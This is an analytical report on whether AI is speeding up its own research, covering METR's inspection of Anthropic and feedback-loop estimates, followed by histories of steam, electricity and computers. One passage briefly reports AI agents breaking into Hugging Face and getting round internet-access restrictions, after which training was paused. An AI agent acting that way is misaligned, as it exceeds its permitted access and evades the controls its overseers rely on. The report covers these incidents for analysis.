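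Frey's contrast with the internet is somewhat exaggerated, since web pages also contain falsehoods and people had to learn which sites to trust. Checking can also become easier. Programmers write automatic tests, and factories inspect a sample of their products. If AI made one serious mistake in ten thousand documents, a firm could check only a sample of them. Frey accepts that AI speeds up work where errors do little harm and results are easy to test. He worries more about agents that move money or delete databases, because a rare mistake can do enough harm to outweigh all the time saved.

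He wants companies to build what he calls verification infrastructure, such as records of where each claim came from and logs of what an agent did. Courts, insurers and professional bodies would have to agree on what counts as a proper check, which takes much longer than releasing a model. Firms may also make the shortage of checkers worse. Junior lawyers and analysts learn to spot errors partly by writing first drafts. A firm that gives those drafts to AI and hires fewer juniors will later have fewer senior people who can tell when AI is wrong.

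## Whether AI research is already accelerating itself

AI now writes most of the code at some of the companies that build it, and the dispute over recursive self-improvement is now about how much this speeds up research. A company can hand much of its research to AI without progressing any faster if the work left to people limits the pace. Progress can also speed up for other reasons, such as more chips. Even an acceleration that AI causes may fade once the company stops adding chips and staff. People who expect an intelligence explosion predict a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without additional chips or staff.

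### Time horizons and the capabilities index

The time horizons in the table are for a 50 per cent success rate, and most come from Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The last column shows Epoch AI's index scores.

| Model | Released | METR time horizon | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 142 |
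| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 |

Both measures sped up around 2024. METR calculated in January 2026 that the longest time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019 to 2025 as a whole, but every 89 days from 2024 on. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Since then, that score has risen by a steady 14 to 16 points a year.

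AI research assistants can hardly explain that change, because it came too early. In January 2025 AI wrote only a few per cent of the code at Anthropic, according to Chan and colleagues. The steady climb since then can also be explained without them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates that imply the index rises about 15 points whenever training compute or software efficiency grows tenfold. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and efficiency grew about threefold a year before 2024. Together these would add about 17 points a year, slightly more than the index has gained. Both growth rates are uncertain for the years since 2024, so this is only a rough check.

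The time horizon estimates have become less precise as they have grown. Lee reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable. It estimates that 31 of its tasks would take a person eight hours or more, but Tadepalli points out that people have completed only five of these under timed conditions. METR found most of the people it timed through its staff's professional contacts. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls this sample small and biased and the tasks contrived.

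METR concedes that its tasks are tidier than real work. A computer can score them, and few of them penalise mistakes or require the model to deal with anyone else. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, on Ramez Naam's site, makes the strongest argument from this weakness. It reports that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests. The length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80 per cent success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted.

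### What the companies report

By May 2026 AI was writing over 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic approved. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These figures measure how much code AI writes, which is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. If a researcher spends 30 per cent of her time writing code and AI does all of it instantly, she can complete 1.43 times as many projects (1/0.7), or fewer if she has to check the code.

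Anthropic also has a broader measure, for which it divided its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. The share of this work that Claude "leads", doing the work itself with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published neither the list of tasks nor the individual scores, so outsiders cannot check the ratings.

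OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. OpenAI wants a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

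Results from outside tests have been less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering by themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about as well on one of the papers. Two papers are a very small sample, but the failure is informative because the agents fell short in judging and developing ideas, the part of research that lines of code do not measure.

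METR tested a narrower skill in July 2026, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent reduction took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to work on the same problem. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found none. The budget up to which a model was cheaper than a person ranged from $0 to $3,300. Beyond that, the models had used up the easy improvements, and more spending brought little.

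In both tests the agents worked alone. Inside the companies, AI mostly assists researchers, who can choose the problem and discard bad ideas early, so researchers and AI together could achieve much more than agents alone.

Companies often try to measure that combined effect by asking their staff. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in early 2026 thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff estimated about 4 times for Claude Mythos Preview. By October, users of Anthropic's best internal model were claiming about 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These answers came from informal polls on Slack. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Even if one person works 12 times faster, the company can gain far less, because colleagues,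 experiments and training runs do not speed up to match.

### METR's inspection of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research. From 12 August to 29 October, a small METR team examined the company's training data, computing power and staffing, the scores of unreleased models, and interviews with about 15 employees. This newer evidence largely supersedes Anthropic's September 2026 report that its pace of progress had not shown a sustained doubling.

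METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If the effects of the different causes add together, Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

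The acceleration barely shows in publicly available models, which explains why Epoch AI's index has kept to its trend. It appears when METR adds models that Anthropic has trained since July but not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the estimates rose over six weeks, from at least 1.5 times in Claude Opus 5.5's documentation to 1.7 in Haiku 5.5's and then 1.9 from METR. Much of the finding therefore depends on a few recent models from one company.

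The estimate also depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times for different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Progress could be fast on easily checked tasks at Anthropic and still be slow on messier work at OpenAI.

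Readers cannot examine most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it under its right to withhold non-public information. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the cuts. He argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, and he agreed with many of its conclusions. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and investors may welcome news of faster progress, but METR reached its conclusions independently.

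Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company reaches when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks that it already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the inspection. METR's companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July were already past the company's early-warning threshold. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too imprecise to show whether the pace has reached 2.

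At double the pace, AI makes two years of progress in one, which is far short of an intelligence explosion. Cotra calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it compounds depends on how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next, which two groups of researchers have tried to estimate.

### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues trace how one small improvement in AI software leads to another. If researchers make the software 1 per cent more efficient, the next model scores about 0.065 points higher on the Epoch index with the same chips. The better model helps researchers get more done, and their extra work makes the software more efficient again. If that second gain is larger than 1 per cent, progress accelerates by itself.

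They have reasonable data for two of the three links. They assume that 1 per cent more research eventually produces 1 per cent more efficiency, because research inputs and efficiency have both roughly tripled every year. The remaining question is how much one index point adds to research productivity. For the loop to return the full 1 per cent, 0.065 points must raise research productivity by 1 per cent, so one point must raise it by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

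For the actual figure they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. The newer model scores 16 points higher. If research productivity rose fourfold in between, as Anthropic's staff believed, each point added

ln 4 / 16 = 1.386 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9 per cent.

The loop then returns about 0.56 per cent for every 1 per cent put in, so an initial gain eventually grows to 2.3 times its size before stopping. In this calculation, AI is amplifying research but could not sustain the acceleration without more chips or people. Productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points to reach 15 per cent a point.

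The 9 per cent is probably too high. It relies on staff opinion and combines Mythos Preview's fourfold uplift with Opus 4.8's index score. It also assumes that total research output rises as much as engineers' productivity. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up only about a third of the cost of developing leading models, and most of the rest went on computing. If people's work has the same weight in research output, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises total output by a factor of only 1.6, or about 3 per cent per index point.

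The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast efficiency and research inputs grow, and published estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. The table shows the threshold for other values. The fivefold growth in inputs is illustrative, but OpenAI's figures suggest that input growth has sped up.

| Efficiency grows each year by a factor of | Research inputs grow each year by a factor of | Gain needed per index point |
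|---|---|---|
| 3 (the paper's choice) | 3 | 15% |
| 2.5 | 3 | 18% |
| 3 | 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 3 | 7% |

With the highest estimate of efficiency growth, even 9 per cent would be enough. Two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft in a note for METR. It also averages over more than a year, although according to the paper each point should add more as AI improves. The estimate came out before METR's inspection. The October staff polls would give a higher figure, but they aren't trusted. The estimate also leaves out the loop through the wider economy, where AI earns revenue that pays for more chips.

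Tadepalli avoids staff opinion by working from trends in AI itself. He calculates a return for each of his model's two requirements, efficiency and capability (the share of tasks AI can do). Like r, both must be above 1 for progress to accelerate. Efficiency has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the staff of leading laboratories by a factor of about 2.4. In continuous growth rates, the kind on which 0.69 a year means doubling, this gives

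efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

For capability he needs to know how fast the share of research that only people can do is shrinking, so he infers it from time horizons. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, a rate of 1.93 a year, and he attributes about 46 per cent of this to software and the rest to more computing power. From the lengths of METR's tasks he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the remaining human work, measured in hours. This corresponds to a factor of 1.31 in the formula. The factor 0.39 reflects how far AI's work on some tasks can make up for scarce human work on others:

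capability returns = (1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) = 3.45.

Both central estimates are above 1, but the 95 per cent intervals run from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew the inputs 200,000 times at random from their plausible ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. Only efficiency was not above 1 in 37 per cent, only capability in 7 per cent, and neither was above 1 in 7 per cent. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose.

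Tadepalli's capability estimate is weaker than it looks, because the 60 per cent comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. If he includes tasks longer than one hour, it drops to about 30 per cent. Anthropic's ratings also point to slower automation. The share of work that Claude does not lead fell from 99 to 74 per cent in five months, a rate that would halve it in about a year. Tadepalli's figures would cut the human share by more than 90 per cent in a year if computing power kept growing as it has. Putting Anthropic's rate into his formula gives capability returns of about 1 instead of 3.45. The comparison is rough, because AI may be able to do work that Anthropic does not yet let it lead and automation may be speeding up.

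Tadepalli also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments, which makes an explosion look too likely, and any AI that chooses research directions better than the best people do, which makes it look too unlikely. The largest uncertainty is how fast AI software becomes more efficient, which also moves the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

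### Harder ideas, scarce chips and data

Direct estimates of r, the returns to research effort, are just as uncertain. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated r for three fields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho had earlier studied computer chess. The table shows figures that Tadepalli collected from both papers.

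| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. That is the most relevant field, but rapid growth in computing power probably biases the estimate upward, because some of the gains credited to researchers' software improvements may have come from the chips. Chan and colleagues also note that most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which biases them downward. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting authors on published papers, which misses much of the work inside companies.

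A shortage of chips for experiments could stop an intelligence explosion even if r is well above 1. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used differences in the relative prices of computing and labour to estimate how easily extra researchers can make up for such a shortage. When they counted all research computing, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means that researchers can make up for it easily. When they assumed that experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the elasticity was about zero, which means that researchers cannot make up for it. OpenAI's spending suggests that companies think experiments matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 it spent about 90 per cent of its research computing on experiments and other work outside the final training of its models.

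METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, chips or data that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion and changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the inspection. The finding is still some evidence against the pessimistic answer. Anthropic's computing power was also growing, so we cannot tell from its experience what would happen if computing power stayed fixed.

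The evidence about scale counts more strongly against a software intelligence explosion. In *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained old kinds of models with and without particular inventions to see how much each had helped. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more the larger the model is. Only a factor of about 2.6, or 9 per cent a year, was independent of scale. If software mostly improves by making better use of ever larger training runs, progress would slow sharply once the runs stopped growing. Using that 9 per cent alone would cut Tadepalli's efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 0.1.

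But companies expected to have more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for different methods, as university laboratories already do. A period when computing grew more than fourfold a year gives little evidence of how well they would succeed, so the 9 per cent figure is more a warning than a forecast.

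Data may limit which abilities improve. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most progress in algorithms has really been progress in data. Companies can filter out bad text only once, but they can keep building new practice problems for their models, and AI can help build them. Practice problems work best where a computer can check the answer, so Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration in fields such as programming and mathematics is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

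If AI speeds up only some parts of AI research, the acceleration could also be short. When training a model has two equally expensive stages and AI can improve only one, total cost can fall by at most half, even if that stage becomes free. Some programs also have little room to improve, since code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call such a short acceleration a growth spurt. A year of doubled progress at one company is too little evidence to tell whether it is a growth spurt or the start of a longer acceleration.

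### Brakes from outside, and the missing figures

Decisions made outside the research may slow it before any of these limits does. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months, and the chips, power stations and money this requires cannot keep growing so fast for long. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and cancellations over three years came to $85 billion, according to figures from *The Economist* quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. The companies have also paused work voluntarily. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after an agent got round restrictions on internet access, OpenAI paused most training and other tool-using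 work with its most capable models, the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer. METR still found that Anthropic's pace doubled in October, so short, partial pauses do not seem to have cancelled the acceleration there.

Most of the figures that would narrow these estimates exist only inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the amount of computing used to develop each model since 2024, which would show how fast efficiency is growing. They also ask how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The companies' disclosures often omit a figure needed to interpret them. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing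 used to run AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, but it did not report the share itself. The share could have risen from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent, which would imply very different amounts of research being done by AI.

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making such reports compulsory. Companies could collect some of the evidence very cheaply by asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress if only the number of researchers doubled, if only the number of chips doubled, and if both doubled. A randomised experiment that gave teams different amounts of AI labour and computing would be more reliable but far more expensive.

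## How long steam, electricity, computers and the internet took

Steam engines, electric motors and computers all improved for decades before they raised productivity much. People who expect AI to spread slowly cite this history, while those who expect it to spread fast point out that the delays have become shorter. Both claims depend on when one starts counting.

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts used an extended version of Solow's growth accounting to measure how much the earlier technologies contributed to growth. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) covers steam in Britain, and *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) adds electricity and information technology in the United States. Crafts treats the new machines as a separate input and adds the savings from making and running them more efficiently. For example, the American stock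 of computer hardware grew by 28.8 per cent a year from 1974 to 1990 but accounted for only about 1 per cent of income, so it added less than 0.3 percentage points a year to growth.

The table combines his figures with those in Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), a history of factory power. The dates for homes come from the US Census Bureau, and those for internet users come from Pew. The date for the end of the computer boom comes from Chad Syverson's 2017 paper on the American productivity slowdown.

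| Technology | Start | Majority use | Productivity growth rises | Contribution to annual growth | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1769, James Watt's patent | Soon after 1830, for mechanical power | 1830, with a peak in 1850–70 | 0.20 points in 1830–50, 0.38 at the peak, 0.21 until 1910 | Crafts |
| Electricity, US | 1882, Thomas Edison sells power | About 1920, for factory machinery | 1919 | About 0.35 points before 1919, 0.98 in 1919–29 | Devine; Crafts |
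| Computers, US | 1951, first American commercial computer | 2000, for homes | 1995 | 0.87 points in 1991–95, 1.79 in 1996–2001; boom over by about 2005 | Crafts; Census Bureau; Syverson |
| Internet, US | 1969, ARPANET, or 1991, the Web | 2000, for adults | 1995 | Part of the same rise | Pew; Syverson |

Computers and the internet share one rise in productivity, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects. The four technologies therefore provide only three cases.

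### Why steam took 80 years

Sixty years after Watt's patent, Britain still got as much power from water as from steam. Water was cheap, and Watt's low-pressure engines burned about 12.5 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour. Running one horsepower of steam in a Lancashire cotton mill cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830.

Steam power became much cheaper only after engineers learned to build reliable high-pressure boilers. The Lancashire boiler of the early 1840s made high pressure worthwhile in textile mills. The annual cost of steam power fell to £13 by 1850, £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services outside transport used hardly any.

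Railways account for 0.26 of the 0.38 percentage points that steam added to growth at its peak. The first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, and by 1855 Britain's railway capital was worth 30 per cent of GDP. Steam's largest effect therefore came from steam railways, which did not exist when Watt patented his engine, rather than from replacing water wheels.

Crafts concludes that steam never contributed as much to annual growth as information technology did even in 1974–90, when information technology added 0.68 percentage points. The comparison slightly favours computers, because American statisticians treat a faster computer as a larger quantity of computing, and nobody has made the same adjustment for steam engines. He estimates that this adjustment adds a little under 0.2 points to the contribution of computers. Removing it would still leave them ahead of steam,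 but would make early computing's contribution roughly equal to electricity's.

### A motor for every machine

Before electricity, one large steam engine or water wheel usually drove a whole factory. It turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If a main shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even when another arrangement would have suited the work better.

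The first factories to use electric power in the 1880s and 1890s mostly replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. Some owners then divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. These plants typically used 20 to 25 per cent less coal, but fuel for power made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a product, so the saving was typically no more than 0.75 per cent of total costs.

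The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which engineers called unit drive. In the 1890s most engineers advised against it except for the biggest machines, because it required five to seven times as much total motor capacity as driving machines in groups. A group's motor had to handle only the group's average load plus a margin, while a separate motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load.

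Once the shafts were gone, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled shorter distances. They could move one machine without stopping the others. Overhead cranes could reach any part of the building, and roofs could be lighter because they no longer held up tons of metal. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports of 20 to 30 per cent more output, or more, from the same floor space, machinery and workers. These were the manufacturers' own estimates, and enthusiasts probably reported more readily than people who regretted the expense. But the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

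Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power for factory machinery in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909 and 78 per cent in 1929. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) attributes much of the delay to existing buildings. Owners had little reason to tear down serviceable factories designed around shafts, so layouts suited to electric motors came mainly with new plants. Architects and engineers also had to gain experience designing them. A Maine shoe factory was still using electric motors to drive its old shafts in 1962.

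Manufacturing output per hour, calculated from Devine's index, grew by 1.3 per cent a year from 1889 to 1919, 5.6 per cent a year in the 1920s, and 2.1 per cent a year from then until 1953. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) connects the acceleration in the 1920s to the new factory design, which saved buildings and equipment as well as labour. In related work, David and Wright compared industries and found that productivity sped up more where unit drive spread further. Crafts uses that result to estimate that reorganisation accounted for 0.7 of the 0.98 percentage points a year that electricity added in the 1920s. Without reorganisation, electricity would have added only about 0.3 points a year, even with most factory machinery electrified.

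Electricity may account for less than the full 0.7 points. After the First World War, wages rose and new laws reduced immigration, which gave American employers another reason to save labour. Managers were also changing how they ran factories at the time, and the industries that bought new motors may have had the most ambitious managers.

### Computers and the Solow paradox

Robert Solow wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour had grown by about 1.5 per cent a year since 1974, compared with about 2.7 per cent in the decades after the Second World War. Economists called this mismatch the Solow paradox. Some thought computers were less useful than they looked, and others thought the statistics failed to capture the gains.

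The economic historian Paul David thought it was too early to judge computers' effect on the economy. David (1989) suggested that people in 1900 could have said that electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics". He dated the start of electricity to the light bulb of 1879 and the first generating stations of 1881, and the start of computers to the memory chips and microprocessors of about 1970. By those dates, computers in 1990 were about as old as electricity was in 1900, when it lit only about 3 per cent of American homes.

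Productivity growth picked up in 1995, so David's 1990 article was right that the gains from computers were still to come. Its comparison with electricity was less useful for predicting when they would arrive. Electricity took 38 years from the first generating stations to the productivity rise of 1919. If computers had followed the same timetable from 1970, their rise would have begun in 2008, but by then the actual rise had ended.

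Crafts doubts that there was much of a paradox. He estimates that information technology already accounted for half of the growth in American output per hour between 1974 and 1990, and that total growth was low because everything else contributed little. He thinks the real puzzle is why economists expected so much so soon from equipment that was still a small part of the capital stock.

Output per hour grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004, then by 1.3 per cent a year from 2005 to 2015, according to Syverson's figures. Growth during the boom was 1.3 points a year faster than before it, which left output per hour about 14 per cent higher than it would have been at the earlier pace. The McKinsey Global Institute found in 2001 that six industries, including computer and chip manufacturing, retail and wholesale trade, accounted for nearly all of the acceleration up to 2000. Walmart had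 used computers to track stock and coordinate deliveries, and its competitors had to reorganise to keep up.

The boom ended although computers and the internet kept improving. John Fernald of the San Francisco Federal Reserve found in 2015 that the slowdown began before the 2008 financial crisis and was concentrated in industries that made information technology or used it heavily. The common explanation that GDP misses most of the value of free services, such as search engines, seems to account for only part of the slowdown. Syverson estimated that without the slowdown, American output in 2015 would have been close to $3 trillion higher, far more than existing estimates of what those services were worth to users.

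Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, objects that commentators on AI rely too heavily on the example of electrification, where the gains eventually came after a long wait. He gives equal weight to the short computer boom and to the boom after the Second World War, which did not depend on radical new technology. The post-war boom also means that faster productivity growth in the AI era wouldn't necessarily be due to AI.

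### The J-curve

Reorganising a business takes work that official statistics mostly miss. Statisticians record a firm's purchase of a computer as an investment, but they treat staff who spend a year redesigning how the firm handles orders as workers who produce nothing for sale. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed in "The Productivity J-Curve" (2021) how this omission can make measured productivity dip before it rises, in the shape of a J.

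In this example, a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. In years 2 and 3, ten of them stop producing to redesign the work. The new methods make the remaining workers 10 per cent more productive in year 3, and everyone 20 per cent more productive in year 4. In the last column, the redesign counts as ten units a year, which is what those ten workers would otherwise have made.

| Year | Workers producing | Workers redesigning | Units for sale | Measured output per worker | Output per worker including the redesign |
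|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 99 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 120 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, rises by 10 per cent and then rises by 21 per cent. With the redesign included, it stays level, rises by 9 per cent and then rises by 10 per cent. The statistics therefore understate growth while firms are investing in new methods and overstate it once they collect the benefits. The later gains also appear in the statistics as pure efficiency, although they are partly a return on an uncounted asset.

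Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used share prices to estimate the size of this hidden investment. Investors often value firms with a lot of software and computers at more than the cost of that equipment, presumably because these firms also have better methods and trained staff. Including these missing assets raised the measured level of American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9 per cent. Share prices also reflect market power and optimism, so some of that increase may not come from reorganisation.

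People can also use the J-curve to excuse any disappointing technology. Productivity figures would be weak if firms were busy redesigning their work around AI, but also if AI were not much use to them. Telling these apart requires evidence from firms, such as how many people they assign to the redesign and whether those that started earlier now produce more.

### Faster arrival, uneven use

Countries adopted new technologies an average of 45 years after they were invented, according to Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's "An Exploration of Technology Diffusion" (2010), which used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The average lag was more than a century for steam and motor ships and less than ten years for the internet. For each decade later that a technology was invented, the lag was 4.3 years shorter on average.

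The internet's lag is short partly because Comin and Hobijn date its invention to 1983, when ARPANET switched to the communication rules the internet still uses. Counting from the first ARPANET message in 1969 would add 14 years. Their data also end in 2003, so they might not include countries that were slow to adopt the newest inventions.

A short adoption lag is weak evidence that a technology will soon change an economy. Comin and Hobijn mostly measured how long technologies took to spread from one country to another. The United States had electric power from the start, but the factory boom came nearly four decades later. A country can also adopt a technology and then hardly use it.

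In "If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?" (2018), Comin and Martí Mestieri measured separately when countries adopted 25 technologies and how intensively they used them. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt new technologies, but have fallen further behind in how intensively they use them. In an earlier version of the paper, Comin and Mestieri estimated that these two trends together explain about 80 per cent of the growth in the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820. AI could therefore reach every country within a few years and still raise incomes mainly in the places that use it heavily.

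### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

Forecasts based on history also depend on what kind of invention AI resembles. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares three inventions. The light bulb made work safer and easier after dark, so productivity grew faster while light bulbs spread. Once every workplace had one, productivity stayed higher but grew no faster than before. The dynamo, which generates electricity, was a general-purpose technology, so it led to a series of gains. The microscope made research more productive, which raised growth in every field that used the results.

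Suppose output per hour normally grows by 1.5 per cent a year and a new technology raises that to 2.5 per cent. The extra growth might last 10 years for a light bulb, 30 for a dynamo and indefinitely for a microscope. The table shows how far output per hour would be above its old path in each case.

| Years since the rise began | Light bulb | Dynamo | Microscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
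| 30 | 10% | 34% | 34% |
| 60 | 10% | 34% | 80% |

No one could tell the three apart from a decade of good productivity figures. The last column also assumes that better research tools raise growth permanently. If ideas keep getting harder to find, as in Jones's model, a single improvement in research tools raises growth for a long time but not forever. To keep growth higher, AI would have to keep making research more productive, which again raises the question of whether it can speed up its own development.

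Baily and colleagues find signs that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology, like the dynamo, and a research tool, like the microscope. It is spreading and has led to new software and ways of working, and researchers use it to analyse data and write papers. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, gives a historical reason to take AI's role in research seriously. He argues that the First Industrial Revolution mattered less for its early productivity growth, which was slow, than for a new method of invention that sped up technological progress in the long run.

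*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), the published version of the Baily paper, predicts a noteworthy productivity gain but treats a wide range of sizes and dates as plausible. The basic technology of computing existed by the end of the 1940s, about fifty years before the productivity surge. According to the paper, the effects of older information technology may also be fading, in which case generative AI would have to replace that lost growth before it could raise total growth.

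Even if AI follows precedent, estimates of when it will bring its main rise in productivity range from 2026 to 2102, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022. Steam's 80-year lag gives 2102, and electricity's 40-year lag gives 2062. The computer's lag gives 2072 if measured from the late 1940s, but 2046 if measured from the first microprocessor in 1971. The Web opened to the public only four years before the 1995 boom, which gives 2026. If AI is dated from the 1950s instead, a 40-year lag like electricity's would have ended in the 1990s.

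The historical cases show that a useful technology can go decades without a visible effect on productivity, for reasons historians can trace. A few years of weak productivity figures after 2022 are therefore poor evidence that AI will never matter much. The big gains from steam and electricity came with railways and redesigned factories, rather than with cheaper versions of what people already did, so changes of that kind are the ones to look for with AI.

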